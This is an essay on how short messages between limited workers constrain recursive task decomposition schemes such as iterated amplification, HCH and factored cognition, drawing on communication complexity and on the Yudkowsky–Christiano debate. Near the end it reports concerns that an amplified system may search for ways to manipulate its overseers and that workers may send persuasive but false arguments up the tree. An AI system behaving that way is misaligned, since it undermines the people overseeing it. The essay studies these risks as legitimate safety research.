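# Bandwidth limits in recursive task decomposition: what short messages between limited workers can and cannot carry

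## Dividing hard thinking among limited workers, and counting the bits between them

Recursive task decomposition answers a hard question by splitting it into easier ones and giving each to a separate worker, which can split it again. A worker here is one copy of a limited agent, either a person or a language model, that does a bounded piece of the task and then stops. A decomposition specifies how the task is split and who may send messages to whom. Large companies divide work in roughly this way. In AI safety research, several proposals would use recursive decomposition to build a very capable system from many copies of a modest one, each of which sees a small part of the problem and passes short messages to the others.

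The standing objection is that those messages may carry too little. A physicist halfway through a derivation holds a great deal in mind, and if the next step needs all of it, a successor who receives one paragraph cannot take that step, however clever she is. It is not settled whether hard problems are really like that. Part of the objection is mathematical, though, and comes from communication complexity. This branch of theoretical computer science, which Andrew Yao founded in 1979, studies how many bits two parties must exchange to compute something that depends on what each of them knows. Proposals to build AI out of short-lived workers mostly discussed the limit informally, as "bandwidth".

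### Why use workers who stop after fifteen minutes

Machine-learning systems learn from examples, and a person can produce many examples of ten-minute work but hardly any of ten-year work, as a reader pointed out in a comment on Goldhaber and Evans's *Solving Math Problems by Relay* (2020). Some tasks have no good human examples at all. *Supervising strong learners by amplifying weak experts* (Christiano, Shlegeris and Amodei, 2018) describes one such task, choosing between two designs for a public transit system, where human judgment may be far from optimal and evidence of how a design turned out takes ten years to arrive.

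Their method, iterated amplification, produces the missing examples from short pieces of work. In amplification, a person splits up a question, an agent answers the parts, and the person combines the answers, so that many calls to a weaker agent form a more capable system. Distillation then trains a fast model to imitate that slow system. The new model replaces the agent, and the cycle repeats. Ajeya Cotra, in *Iterated Distillation and Amplification* (2018), writes the loop as one line of pseudocode, A ← Distill(Amplify(H, A)), where H is the human and A the current model. She compares it with the Go program AlphaGo Zero, in which a slow search through possible moves improves on a neural network's initial choice, and the network then learns to predict what the search would have chosen.

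An example of Christiano's shows one round. A person has twenty seconds to say whether table salt or table sugar is more soluble in water, and has an assistant that does not know the answer when asked outright. The person instead asks smaller questions, starting with how solubility is measured. The assistant replies that it is measured by how much of a substance dissolves in a fixed quantity of water. The person then asks separately how much salt and how much sugar dissolve in a litre, and the assistant answers 360 grams and 2 kilograms. The person can now reply that sugar is about six times as soluble. This answer is worth training on because the assistant could not produce it alone.

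The assistants can have assistants of their own. If this continues without end, the result is HCH ("humans consulting HCH"), Christiano's name for an idealised unlimited tree in which a person answers a question by putting sub-questions to copies of the same arrangement. *Factored Cognition*, a project page by the research non-profit Ought, starts from a finite version in which a person has fifteen minutes and a hundred equally able assistants, who each have fifteen minutes and a hundred assistants of their own. Three layers of assistants under the first person bring the total to 1,010,101 workers and, at 2,000 hours a year, about 126 years of full-time labour, which distillation is meant to avoid.

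After training, Christiano and colleagues discard the tree and keep a single network that sends no messages. The messages still matter because the network's training answers come from the tree. William Saunders, in *Understanding Iterated Distillation and Amplification* (2018), therefore bounds what the method can accomplish by what the human could do when free to delegate to copies of himself, which is HCH. Cotra lists a related condition for success, that some people are general enough to eventually solve anything an arbitrarily intelligent system could solve, given similar assistants and unlimited memory and time. The bandwidth objection is a reason to doubt that condition when each person works briefly and passes on little.

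There is some evidence that iterated amplification needs fewer examples than ordinary training. Christiano and colleagues trained a model on five artificial tasks, such as finding the distance between two points in a network of 64. Iterated amplification needed between 6,000 and 24,000 calls to the procedure that split up the problems, while ordinary training on correct answers took tens of millions of examples. But they used a hand-written algorithm in place of the human, and they point out that the experiments don't show whether people can split up interesting real problems.

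A second reason to use separate workers for short periods is oversight. In a scheme that Andreas Stuhlmüller of Ought described in a 2018 talk, each worker spends about fifteen minutes in a workspace that exchanges only questions and answers with the others. No hidden state can build up over time, and anyone can check the reasoning by reading those exchanges. The restriction on communication is therefore partly deliberate, but it limits what workers can ask. Stuhlmüller's example was that if workers can only send plain text, one cannot ask another why the protagonist of a novel crashed the car, because the novel does not fit in the question.

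### Counting what crosses a cut

A cut divides the workers in a decomposition, along with the data they can see, into two groups. Anything one group learns from the other must pass through the messages between them. In the solubility example, one cut separates the assistant who finds the figure for salt from the other workers. That assistant may have a whole chemistry handbook but sends back only one number, which fits in twelve bits if the figures are whole grams below 4,096.

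The general bound takes a few steps. Suppose the workers on the left know x, those on the right know y, and the right-hand side must output f(x, y), a result that depends on both. A single message of b bits crosses from left to right, so there are 2^b messages it could be. Now sort the possible values of x into classes. Two values x and x′ belong to the same class if f(x, y) = f(x′, y) for every y that might come up, since the difference between them then never matters. If they belong to different classes, there is at least one y for which the right answers differ. Were the left-hand side to send the same message for both, the right-hand side would face the same message and the same y in two situations, would give the same output in each, and would be wrong in one. Every class therefore needs a message of its own. With K classes,

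2^b ≥ K, or equivalently b ≥ log₂ K.

Rounded up to a whole number, log₂ K bits are also enough, because the left-hand side can number the classes and send the number.

The message length depends on K, the number of classes, which can be small even when x is very long. Suppose x is a string of a million bits. If the right-hand side must determine whether the number of ones is odd or even, there are two classes and one bit is enough. If it must count the ones, twenty bits are enough. If it must find the bit at position y, and the left-hand side does not have y, every string is its own class, so no short summary exists and the message must be a million bits long.

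If messages can go in both directions, that last job becomes trivial. The right-hand side sends the position, which takes twenty bits, and gets one bit back. This is a large part of why a worker who can ask questions is much better placed than one who only receives a note.

Two-way exchange has its own lower bound, which comes from a table with a row for every x, a column for every y, and the right answer in each cell. Each bit from the left-hand side rules out some rows, and each bit from the right rules out some columns, so the remaining cells always form a block where certain rows cross certain columns. If both sides are to know the answer when they stop, every cell in that block must contain the same answer. An exchange of b bits can end in at most 2^b different blocks, so b must be at least the base-2 logarithm of the smallest number of single-answer blocks into which the table can be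 divided.

### Two files, with certainty and without

The standard example is checking whether two million-bit files, held in different places, are identical. If the answer must be certain, no plan is much better than sending one whole file. For any two different files x and x′, the cell where both sides hold x and the cell where both hold x′ each contain "same". A block containing both cells would also contain the cell where the left side holds x and the right holds x′, and there the answer is "different". Each of the 2^1,000,000 possible files therefore needs its own block, so the exchange takes about a million bits.

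Checking whether two files are identical takes far fewer bits if the two sides accept a tiny chance of error. They agree beforehand on a random selection of positions in the file. The sender reports whether the bits at those positions contain an odd or even number of ones, and the receiver checks the same positions in her copy. The results always match if the files are identical, and match exactly half the time if they differ. Repeating this with forty independent selections takes forty bits and leaves a chance of one in 2^40, about one in a trillion, of missing a difference. If the two sides share no random choices in advance, the sender has to include some in the message, and a standard fingerprint of about eighty bits reduces the chance of error to one in a million.

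Randomness makes it possible to check whether two things match using few bits, but other questions about them can still require nearly as many bits as sending the data itself. In the one-way task of naming the bit at a position the sender doesn't know, the message must exceed half a million bits for the receiver to be right nine times in ten. To find out whether two long lists have any item in common, the parties need a number of bits proportional to the length of the lists, even with randomness and unlimited back-and-forth.

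### From files to thoughts

To apply the bound to a long piece of thinking, we can make the cut in time, with everything the earlier workers did on the left and everything still to do on the right. The working state, which is the intermediate information a computation must keep in order to continue, has to cross the cut. K is the number of working states that require different continuations. The bandwidth objection is then the claim that, for hard problems, log₂ K exceeds the number of bits in any message the scheme allows. Nobody has worked out K for writing a textbook or inventing a branch of mathematics, so for such tasks the claim is a conjecture, and it may hold for some and not others.

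The application also has a gap. The bound counts only information that the right-hand side lacks, and it assumes no limit on how long either side computes. A 600-digit number, for example, takes about 2,000 bits to write down. Factoring it with the usual sieving methods produces gigabytes of intermediate results, all of which follow from the number and from arbitrary choices that a successor could make afresh. A successor who had the number and unlimited time would need no message, but she does need one if she has only fifteen minutes. For problems with a short statement, then, the objection is about work that a successor has no time to redo, which the theorem does not quantify. The theorem applies fully when the input is too large for one worker to read, or when different workers hold different parts of it.

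### What a 300-word note holds

In 1951, Claude Shannon estimated how much information ordinary English carries by having people guess the next letter of a text. His estimate was between 0.6 and 1.3 bits per character, counting spaces. A 300-word note has about 1,650 characters, so it carries roughly 1,000 to 2,100 bits. About 2,000 bits is a slightly generous working figure.

Workers who had agreed on a code could fit more bits into a note, since it would not have to be good English. The number of tokens, the word fragments that language models read and write, sets an upper limit. Three hundred words make about 400 tokens. With a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens, each one carries at most 16.6 bits, so the note holds under 7,000 bits even if any sequence of tokens counts as a possible message. At that rate the million-bit file would fill about 150 notes, compared with 500 in ordinary prose.

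These figures count only information that the reader could not have supplied herself. The message "Use Lagrange multipliers" takes about thirty bits, but it can start a mathematician on a method that takes a chapter to explain, because she has already learned it. Ought's *Scalable mechanisms for solving cognitive tasks* explicitly assumes that every worker has the same background knowledge, so a note needs to include only what the workers have found out since they started. A note has to explain in full any concept that is new to all of them.

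### Four limits that are easy to confuse

"Bandwidth" can refer to several limits. One is the message budget, the largest number of bits one worker may pass to another. Another is the reading limit, the most information a worker can take in before it stops, which for a language model is the context window. Designs also differ in how many workers they allow, from a few to a practically unlimited number, and in whether workers can see the original input or only what other workers pass on. A design can be strict about one of these limits and loose about another, and fixing one often doesn't help with the rest.

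If each of the hundred assistants in Ought's example sends back 300 words, the person they report to receives 30,000 words. Reading them all at 250 words a minute would take two hours, and she has fifteen minutes. Even if she did nothing but read, she would get through 3,750 words, about 37 from each assistant, so allowing longer messages would not help her.

Adding workers helps in some schemes but not in others. Ought's *A taxonomy of approaches to capability amplification* writes a scheme as f(x, n), where x is the task and n is the number of calls the scheme may make to a human worker. HCH is the case where n is unbounded. In a hint chain, each worker leaves one short note for the next, so only one note passes between any two neighbours, however long the chain is. In a tree, a worker can send many questions to other workers, choosing each in light of earlier answers, until she reaches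 her reading limit.

Access to the input can matter more than all of this. According to the same taxonomy, a scheme whose workers must spell out all their data in messages fails at sorting a list of a million items, because nobody can get the list to the first worker. Ought's remedy is the pointer, a short address that stands for stored data. Christiano and colleagues likewise let the person who splits the question look at small parts of a large document as needed. They hope the sub-questions will shrink until each depends on an isolated fact.

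One of the paper's test tasks shows how much shorter messages can be when every worker has access to the input. The input is a fixed shuffle of 64 items, and the task is to find where a given item ends up after the shuffle has run k times, with k below 64. To find where an item lands after 20 shuffles, a worker asks where it lands after 10, then asks where the item in that position lands after 10 more. Each question names an item and a count, at six bits each, and each answer takes six bits. Describing the whole shuffle takes 296 bits, but no worker has to send that description because any worker can look up a single step in the stored input. If workers couldn't look up the input, a worker who had seen the shuffle might instead leave a note for another who must answer any such question alone. No two shuffles give the same set of answers, so the note would need all 296 bits, which would still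 fit in a few sentences. For a shuffle of a million items, the note would need more than 18 million bits, while the name of an item in a question would grow only from six bits to twenty.

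## A chain of assistants who each leave one hint

A hint chain is about the simplest way to give a problem more thinking time than one worker has, and the bandwidth objection applies to it most directly. In 2016, Paul Christiano sketched a two-worker version called "preprocessing" as a warm-up for more elaborate schemes. An agent has to respond to an observation, which might be a question. Before it responds, a fresh copy of the agent gets the same observation and is told to think about it and write a useful hint for the responding agent. The copy stops after writing the hint, and the responding agent then sees both the observation and the hint. Christiano hoped only for a small gain. The pair has twice as long to think as one agent, and it does not seem hard to write a hint that is better than nothing.

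Ought extends this to n workers in a row and calls it "iteration". Each worker sees the problem x, the number of calls that remain, and whatever the previous worker wrote. For three workers the formula is

f(x, 3) = H(x, 0, H(x, 1, H(x, 2, "init"))),

where H is a person with fifteen minutes. The innermost bracket comes first. Suppose x is the product 351 × 5,019, which Ought uses to illustrate a different scheme. The first worker sees the problem, the number 2 and the placeholder "init". She multiplies 5,019 by 300 and writes down 1,505,700. The next worker sees the problem, the number 1 and her figure. He adds 50 × 5,019 and writes down 1,756,650. The last worker sees the problem, the number 0 and his figure, adds 5,019 once more, and answers 1,761,669.

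The workers don't have to write down which digits are done if they agree beforehand to take the hundreds first and the units last. The count of remaining calls then shows where they are, so the note needs only a running total, which fits in 21 bits. Some very short notes work only because the workers have this count.

In Ought's chain, the last worker reads a single note, however many people came before her. The last worker gets slightly more to read in iterated amplification, which applies Christiano's two-worker scheme repeatedly to its own result. In each round the improved agent replaces both the hint-writer and the responder, so the number of workers doubles and the last responder gets one more hint. Twenty rounds involve about a million workers, and the last one reads twenty hints. At 300 words each, the hints total 6,000 words, which take 24 minutes to read at 250 words a minute.

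### What gets through one note

At any point in the chain, everything the later workers gain from the earlier ones has to fit in a single note. A 300-word note carries about 2,000 bits, and this limit stays the same even after a million people have worked on the problem.

How much this hurts depends on the problem. Suppose a million numbers, each between 1 and 1,000,000, arrive one at a time, and each worker sees only one number and the previous note. If the goal is the sum, the note is a running total. It never exceeds a trillion, so it fits in 40 bits, and a stream twice as long would need only one more bit.

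The workers could instead have to raise an alarm whenever a number has come up before. If the first half-million numbers were all different, they could be any set of half a million numbers. For any two such sets, some number belongs to one and not the other, and if that number arrives next, the worker should raise the alarm for only one of the sets. Each set therefore needs its own note. There are about 2^999,990 ways to choose half a million numbers out of a million, so the note needs almost a million bits, or about 500 pages of 300 words. A sheet with a tick-box for every number would use exactly a million bits. Doubling both the stream and the range of numbers doubles the length of the note. Even if each worker may be wrong one time in ten, the note still needs more than a quarter of a million bits.

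The difficulty disappears if workers can look back at the whole stream. To find out whether any number occurs twice, each worker compares one pair of entries, using her count to determine which pair. The note is a single bit that records whether anyone has found a match. This takes about 500 billion workers instead of a million. The shorter note therefore requires many more steps than the million-bit note did, and nearly everything that chains with very short notes can do relies on the same tradeoff.

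### Small memory and unlimited time

Such chains can do some hard computation if their workers can re-read the input, contrary to a strong version of the objection.

At each step, a computer with little memory consults that memory, reads some of its input, and updates the memory. A hint chain can copy any such computer by having each worker carry out one step and pass on the contents of the memory as the note. Conversely, a computer can run any hint chain whose workers follow fixed rules, if it has room for one note, the count, and the working memory of a single worker. So a hint chain with access to its input is a small-memory machine that runs for as many steps as there are workers, and complexity theorists have studied such machines since the 1960s.

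One of their models matches Ought's formula almost term for term. Vollmer's *A Generalized Quantifier Concept in Computational Complexity Theory* describes it as the "bottleneck machine" of Jin-Yi Cai and Merrick Furst. The machine splits a long computation into a row of small local ones that all follow the same program. Each receives only the original input, its own number i, and a string of k bits from its neighbour, and it passes k bits on. k stays the same however large the problem gets.

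These machines can solve every problem in PSPACE, the class of problems solvable with memory polynomial in the length of the input and no limit on time. One such problem is to determine which player can force a win in the board game Hex, on a board of any size. In Vollmer's proof, the note specifies one of the 120 ways to arrange five objects, which takes seven bits.

But the chain is very long. *Branching-time model checking of one-counter processes* (2009) defines it as having 2^p(n) stages, where n is the length of the input and p is a polynomial. For Hex on the ordinary 11 × 11 board, each worker in effect examines one complete line of play, and two players can fill the 121 cells in more than 10^200 orders.

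The chain also depends heavily on the count, which every worker receives in addition to the seven-bit note. A number that distinguishes 10^200 lines of play is more than 660 bits long. The count carries no findings, since it changes by one each time regardless of what anyone has discovered, but it does identify the next line of play. Without it, a very short note would be nearly useless. Workers who follow fixed rules and see only the problem and the note will do the same thing whenever they receive the same note, so once a note recurred, the chain would repeat itself forever. With five possible notes and no count, the chain could take at most five useful steps.

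### Five possible notes

With the count in place, five possible notes are enough to compute every function in the class NC1, even in chains of more moderate length. Barrington (1986) proved this in *Bounded Width Branching Programs*. A branching program is a chart of a hint chain, with a layer for each worker and a point in each layer for each possible note. Its width is the number of points in a layer.

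NC1 contains the functions that circuits of two-input gates can compute with a depth that grows only with the logarithm of the input length. Depth is the number of gates a signal passes through. Multiplying two whole numbers is in this class, and so is determining whether a majority of a million voters said yes. A chain of assistants can decide the vote by passing along a running count, which takes 20 bits. Allan Borodin and colleagues had conjectured that a chain of polynomial length could not compute majority with any fixed number of possible notes. Barrington's theorem shows that five possible notes are enough, so each assistant needs to pass on less than three bits.

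The note is a number from 1 to 5. Each worker finds the instruction with her own number on a list. It names one bit of the input to look up, and says how to change the note if that bit is 1 and how to change it if the bit is 0. Every change is a shuffle, meaning that it sends the five numbers to five different numbers. Two shuffles are enough to show the trick:

- α moves each number one place along the loop 1 → 2 → 3 → 4 → 5 → 1.
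- β does the same along the loop 1 → 3 → 5 → 4 → 2 → 1.

Suppose the chain must find out whether two input bits, p and q, are both 1. Four workers can do it, starting from the note "1". The first applies α if p is 1, and the second applies β if q is 1. The third reverses α if p is 1, and the fourth reverses β if q is 1. A worker whose bit is 0 passes the note on unchanged.

If only p is 1, the note goes from 1 to 2 and back to 1. If only q is 1, it goes from 1 to 3 and back to 1. If both are 1, β comes between α and its reversal, so the reversals don't cancel the original steps, and the note goes from 1 to 2, 1, 5, and then 3. So the final note is "3" if both bits are 1, and "1" otherwise.

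This method can be nested, although combining just two bits doesn't require five notes. When both bits are 1, the four workers together move all five numbers round in a single loop, just as α and β do. After some relabelling, the group of four can therefore stand in for one worker in a larger group, which tests whether two such results both hold. Negating a result takes no extra workers, because it only changes the last instruction in the group. "And" and "not" are enough to build any circuit. The method fails with four or fewer numbers, because everything cancels after a few levels of nesting.

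Each level of the circuit multiplies the number of workers by four, so a circuit of depth d needs 4^d workers. For a balanced formula with about a million inputs, the depth is 20 and the chain has 1.1 trillion workers. Cai and Lipton (1994), in *Subquadratic Simulations of Balanced Formulae by Branching Programs*, shortened the chain for a balanced formula of size s to about s^1.81 workers, or roughly 80 billion here, ignoring constant factors. Since a shuffle never sends two different numbers to the same place, a single wrong note anywhere leads to a wrong note at the end, unless a later mistake undoes it.

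The method also relies on someone having written the instructions. *Computation with Large Advice* (2023) restates Barrington's theorem in terms of a machine with constant memory that reads the instructions from a list of "advice" about as long as the chain. Nobody has to write the list out in full, because a short rule can often generate any instruction from its number. Barrington (1989), in *Bounded-width polynomial-size branching programs recognize exactly those languages in NC1*, proved a version of the theorem for programs that have such a rule. Even with such a rule, someone who knew how to compute the function had to design the circuit first.

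This makes the theorem a poor guide to how a group of people might solve a problem that none of them understands. A worker who receives the note "4" learns nothing about the subject and has no basis for deciding what to try next, so she can only follow the list. But the theorem does show that a computation need not pass on its intermediate results in any recognisable form, since the majority chain never passes on a count of the votes.

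### A square root for longer computations

NC1 covers only fairly easy functions. For any computation that takes t steps, the simplest chain copies the computer's whole memory into every note, which may take about t bits because a computer can write something new at every step. In 1975 John Hopcroft, Wolfgang Paul and Leslie Valiant reduced this to t/log t. *Simulating Time With Square-Root Space* (Williams, 2025) reduced it to about √(t log t). The 2025 theorem applies to multitape Turing machines, idealised computers that store data on several tapes and move at most one cell along each tape per step. For a trillion steps, ignoring constant factors, the 1975 method needs about 25 billion bits and the 2025 method about 6.3 million.

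According to Williams, theorists seem to have commonly believed for decades that no such large saving was possible, and some had built other results on that belief. Communications of the ACM's *You need much less memory than time* mentions a 1986 result by Michael Sipser that rested on an assumption the new theorem rules out. The bandwidth objection rests on a similar intuition, that long work must have a large working state, but nobody has studied that intuition nearly as closely for human thought as theorists have for Turing machines.

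The proof recomputes results instead of storing them. Williams divides the t steps into blocks of b steps each. How a block ends depends on how the previous block ended and what was last written on the stretches of tape that the current block uses. These facts come from a small, constant number of earlier blocks. This gives a tree, with the final block at the top, the blocks it depends on below it, and so on down to the input. The tree has up to t/b levels, and each result in it takes about b bits.

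The obvious way to evaluate the tree is to store one unfinished b-bit result for each of its t/b levels, which takes t bits and so saves no space. Williams instead uses an algorithm that James Cook and Ian Mertz published in 2024. It lets all the levels share one workspace of about b bits and needs only about log b more bits per level. Each level adds its result to the workspace's existing contents, and later passes cancel the old contents, much as the reversals do in Barrington's chain. The total is about b + (t/b) log b bits. Increasing b makes the tree shorter but the workspace larger, and the best compromise is a b of about √(t log t).

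The Cook–Mertz algorithm is slow because it takes a number of steps exponential in b to process a single block, and it processes the same blocks repeatedly. For the trillion-step computation, b is about 6.3 million, so the number of steps would have something like two million digits. A chain of workers could finish in principle, but that is more steps than any physical system could carry out.

The workers' instructions in Williams's method are the original program and the procedure for simulating it, which stay the same length however long the computation runs. But the method requires a program, and we have one for adding up a ledger but not for writing a good textbook. If a computer can simulate a brain, an expert's brain could serve as the program, but the workers would then need a complete description of it.

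The theorem also doesn't show that 300-word notes are enough for long computations. If 2,000 bits is the whole memory, then √(t log t) reaches that size when t is about 225,000, again ignoring constants. An ordinary processor runs that many steps in well under a millisecond. The theorem covers every computation, including those hardest to compress, and many need far less memory than it allows. But someone who thinks that a long piece of reasoning can be carried out through such notes has to show it for that kind of reasoning.

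How the original computer reaches its data also matters. Williams could not extend the proof to all random-access machines, which can jump to any place in memory, as real computers do. In *Some Recent Developments in Space Complexity*, Williams (2026) announced that he and Danil Sibgatullin had proved generalisations beyond multitape machines. A square-root bound for single-tape machines had stood since 1968, but the *OpenAI Math Collection* (2026) includes a simulation of them whose memory grows as the two-fifths power of t.

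Saving memory is much harder when a computation flips coins. For such computations, Ben Daniel (2026), in *Randomized, Quantum and Postselected Multitape Time in Deterministic Space t/sqrt(log t)*, proves a bound of t/√(log t), which reduces the memory for a trillion steps by a factor of only about six. Williams's method doesn't carry over because it recomputes the same block many times, and, as Ben Daniel points out, a randomized machine would have to see the same coin flips each time. Human workers have a similar problem when a note leaves out a result because someone can work it out again. The chain then relies on the next person getting the same result, but two people who spend fifteen minutes on an open-ended question often get different ones.

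### What extra workers cannot replace

A hint chain's memory still limits which problems it can solve, however many workers it has. That memory consists of the note, the number of remaining calls and one worker's scratch paper. Richard Stearns, Juris Hartmanis and Philip Lewis proved in 1965 that machines with more memory can solve problems that machines with much less cannot solve in any number of steps. But a chain can carry out an extremely long computation as long as the state between steps stays small.

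In a chain of people, what a note can leave out depends on how long it would take to work out again. If a lemma takes ten minutes to prove, the note can omit it, because the next worker can prove it and still have five minutes left. If it takes a month, the note must state the lemma, or many later workers will have to spend their turns proving it again. Until they finish, part of every note must record where the main argument stopped and what it needed the lemma for. If the proof depends on another month-long lemma that nobody wrote down, the notes must also record where the first lemma's proof stopped.

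## A textbook on general relativity by people who work for one day

A note can at least state a lemma that took a month to prove, but some ideas have short statements that mean nothing to a reader who hasn't spent years preparing for them. Christiano raised this difficulty against his own proposal in 2016. Suppose a group of any size has to write a very good textbook on general relativity, Einstein's theory of gravity. Each person works for only one day, and none of them has ever encountered calculus.

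The most natural plans need at least one person who understands the theory, but it may be impossible to teach it to anyone in a day. The understanding would then have to be spread over many people, none of whom understands the theory alone, and they would still have to write sentences that explain it correctly. Christiano thought this sounded hard. If no arrangement of one-day workers can write the book, no number of rounds of iterated amplification will produce a system that can.

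Longer messages would not help, even if earlier workers had written perfect lessons leading from arithmetic to general relativity and could pass on every page. Someone who reads 250 words a minute for eight hours gets through 120,000 words, or about 800,000 bits, as much as 400 of the 300-word notes in a hint chain. But physics students usually need several years to learn this material, and they spend much of that time on exercises. The binding limit is the reading limit, which for unfamiliar mathematics is far below 120,000 words a day.

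### An idea with no everyday comparison

Eliezer Yudkowsky set a similar test in *Challenges to Christiano's capability amplification proposal* (2018), published on LessWrong and the Machine Intelligence Research Institute's site with Christiano's replies between the paragraphs. Yudkowsky's workers also work for only one day. They are clever, but they start the day knowing only arithmetic with particular numbers and reach algebra by evening. He asked how a system of such workers could invent Hessian-free optimisation, a method of training neural networks.

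Training a network means adjusting its parameters, the numbers that determine its behaviour, to reduce its error. The simplest method is to calculate how steeply the error slopes in each direction and take a step downhill. But slopes alone can mislead about how far to step. For example, if a network has two parameters, x and y, and its error is 50x² + ½y², then at x = 1 and y = 100 the slope is 100 in both directions, yet the lowest point, x = y = 0, is 1 unit away in x and 100 in y. The curvature, which measures how fast the slope changes, is 100 in the x direction and 1 in the y direction. Dividing each slope by its curvature gives steps of 1 and 100, which reach the lowest point exactly.

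In a real network, changing one parameter also alters the slopes for the others, so the curvature is a table, called the Hessian, with an entry for every pair of parameters. For a network with a million parameters, it has a trillion entries. Hessian-free optimisation uses the curvature without writing out the table. It measures the slopes at the current point and again a tiny distance away in a chosen direction, and the difference shows how the slopes change along that direction. A few hundred measurements in well-chosen directions usually give a good step.

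Yudkowsky knew that hardly anyone still used Hessian-free optimisation in 2018. He chose it because it has no obvious everyday comparison that would explain it well enough for someone to use it in a design. Second derivatives can be explained by comparison with acceleration. He thought that even if a good comparison for Hessian-free optimisation existed, someone who didn't understand calculus would be unlikely to come up with it. The instruction "use Hessian-free optimisation" fits in any note, but a worker who learned algebra that afternoon couldn't follow it.

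### Yudkowsky's dilemma

If no worker can learn enough in a day to understand the method, the group either never arrives at it or arrives at it without any member understanding it. Yudkowsky thought failure quite possible, and he wasn't sure that people with an IQ of 90 who each lived for one day would ever invent the wheel.

If the group succeeds, its members are working as parts of a machine. Each follows rules, like the workers in Barrington's chain, and the understanding exists only in the pattern of messages between them. Yudkowsky compares this to the philosopher John Searle's Chinese room, a thought experiment in which a person who knows no Chinese produces fluent answers in Chinese by following written rules for handling symbols. Yudkowsky points out that this person could not use the room to order the food he likes.

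That is a problem for safety, because the proposal relies on the workers' good intentions, and a person's intentions can only guide what she understands. A worker may refuse to write down a symbol, but if she can't tell what the system is designing, or for what purpose, her refusals won't steer it towards good ends. Yudkowsky concluded that well-meaning workers do not make a well-meaning system without some further assumption, and he did not know which assumption Christiano wanted to make. He also described a worse possibility, in which the group as a whole searches for whatever wins its members' approval. He expected a search much more capable than the members to find ways to manipulate them.

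Barrington's workers have instructions from someone who understood the function. Nobody in Yudkowsky's group could write such instructions, so the group would have to find them by a process its members can't judge.

Christiano agreed that well-meaning workers can carry out a harmful computation, but he thought systems become harmful only when something in them optimises for the wrong thing. He hoped to start with workers who don't do this and combine them in ways that add ability but not harmful optimisation. Whether that is possible depends on how far people can divide up thinking, which he wanted to settle by experiments on simple tasks.

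He also thought that a group could hold a theory that no member holds. One worker might be responsible for condition A and another for condition B, while other workers reason about "the one thing that satisfies both A and B". He asked his critics to name something a person can do with a theory in her head that such a group cannot.

Communication complexity gives a partial answer. If someone proposes a candidate, the workers responsible for A and B can test it and reply with one bit each. Finding a candidate can take much more communication. If each condition can't be summarized more briefly than as a long list of acceptable candidates, the two workers have to find an item that appears on both lists. If the conditions have short summaries, one worker can send hers to the other, and the remaining difficulty is the time it takes to work out what A and B imply together.

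When Yudkowsky used calculus as an example in an earlier discussion, Christiano answered that people can divide anything they can formalise. A worker can apply the rules of calculus one line at a time without seeing the whole derivation. Intuition mainly helps people reach conclusions faster than they would by following the rules, and the amplified system doesn't need to be fast. Christiano acknowledged that this brings back the worry about workers who don't understand what they are running. They would need a way to tell whether a theory only makes predictions or is itself pursuing a goal. He hoped they could divide up that inspection too. His reply doesn't cover skills that a person has learned but can't put into words.

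In 2018 Christiano expected good demonstrations within a year or two. He did not expect one of Hessian-free optimisation itself, because inventing algorithms was far beyond the machine learning of the time. When a reader of Yudkowsky's post asked about the demonstrations two years later, Christiano replied that work on some easier physics questions was making reasonable progress, but much more slowly than he had hoped. He invited the reader to check again in a year and, if things looked no better, to count that as further evidence.

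### Spending the whole week catching up

How serious the difficulty is depends on how long each worker works. In the comments on Yudkowsky's post, one reader doubted that short-lived workers could safely solve a problem that would take a first-rate scientist a year, such as how to upload a human brain to a computer. Christiano asked whether 100,000 scientists who each thought for a week, one after another, could not match one scientist who thought for a year. He could imagine them falling short on problems that need unusual creativity, or complex concepts that people handle by intuition, but not on brain uploading.

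The reader agreed that the 100,000 scientists could probably do it, but did not think ten million scientists with ten minutes each could match one scientist with a week, unless they became "human transistors". In a week, a scientist could spend a day or two learning what the others had found and still have time to add something.

The length of a shift can limit how much the group accumulates. Suppose that every worker must learn everything found so far before adding to it, and that each day of findings takes a hundredth of a day to learn. The learning has to fit within one shift, so with five-day shifts the group can never accumulate more than 500 days of findings, however many scientists take part. With ten-minute shifts, the limit is 1,000 minutes, or about two working days. The group can escape this limit by finding shorter ways to state what it knows, as good textbooks do, or by arranging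 the work so that nobody has to learn all of it.

Another commenter doubted that creative science allows either. The commenter argued that many search procedures have a "wide" working state, which includes where the search is now, where it has been, and earlier judgments about where to go. Some procedures have a compact state, such as the simplex algorithm, a standard way to find the best plan under a set of linear constraints. It keeps everything in one table of numbers, so a new worker could take over after every step. The commenter did not expect the most important scientific and engineering problems to have such a compact state. A scientist might spend the whole week absorbing what had happened so far and vanish before she could add anything, and her successor would then do the same.

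The commenter also described links between the branches of a search. In a game, each worker might examine one position, ask other workers about the positions that could follow, and report to the worker above. This works if nothing learned in one branch is useful in another. But a player who discovers a trap in one line of play will look for it in others. The neural network in AlphaGo, a Go program from the AI company DeepMind, learned only between games, so every worker could have used the same copy of it. A program that learned while choosing a move would need messages between branches.

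Christiano replied that workers can do without sideways messages if they repeat work. A worker who needs a result from another branch can ask for it as a sub-question of her own, which reruns that branch's entire computation. He called this unrolling. If every branch uses the results of all earlier branches and nobody saves any results, each branch takes twice as much work as the one before, and the thirtieth takes about 537 million times as much as the first.

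But Christiano meant the trained model to answer in place of most of the tree's workers, so nobody would have to run the full tree. The tree's size affects how many rounds of training the method needs, but otherwise has little direct effect on the resources it uses.

Unrolling removes the sideways link but not the reading limit. The worker still receives the other branch's result as a message. If a lesson emerges only from a thousand branches taken together, she has to read a thousand reports or rely on someone's summary of them. Christiano planned to distribute the state over many workers, and he called it an open question whether that works. He asked for particular kinds of state that nobody could divide this way. The commenter had described the scientist's predicament without naming a specific piece of science that causes it.

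### Why organisations split problems badly

Large organisations already divide problems among people who each see a small part, and they often do it badly. John Wentworth, an alignment researcher who had worked in and around growing companies, thinks the main cause is a scarcity of good interfaces rather than employees pursuing their own interests. HCH, the unlimited tree of people consulting copies of themselves, would largely avoid conflicts of interest, since all its members want the same thing. A good interface is a place where a problem can be split so that the people on each side need to tell each other very little. In terms of the communication bound, it is a cut that few bits have to cross. Such cuts are hard to find in a problem that nobody has split before, and Wentworth remarks that anyone who could find them reliably would make a great deal of money.

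Part of his evidence comes from start-ups of about 20 people, which had coordination problems even though nearly everyone shared the company's goals. A software team may build the wrong thing even when its manager explains the whole problem without splitting it. People who lack background knowledge can't distinguish real expertise from a convincing imitation, and they can't delegate this judgment because they would first have to judge whom to trust with it.

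Wentworth describes another danger, which grows with the size of the tree. A worker far down the tree might ignore the question and send up an argument that the person at the top urgently needs to hear something else. If the argument is persuasive, other workers pass it on, whether or not it is true. In a large enough tree, the messages that reach the top may be the most persuasive of an enormous number.

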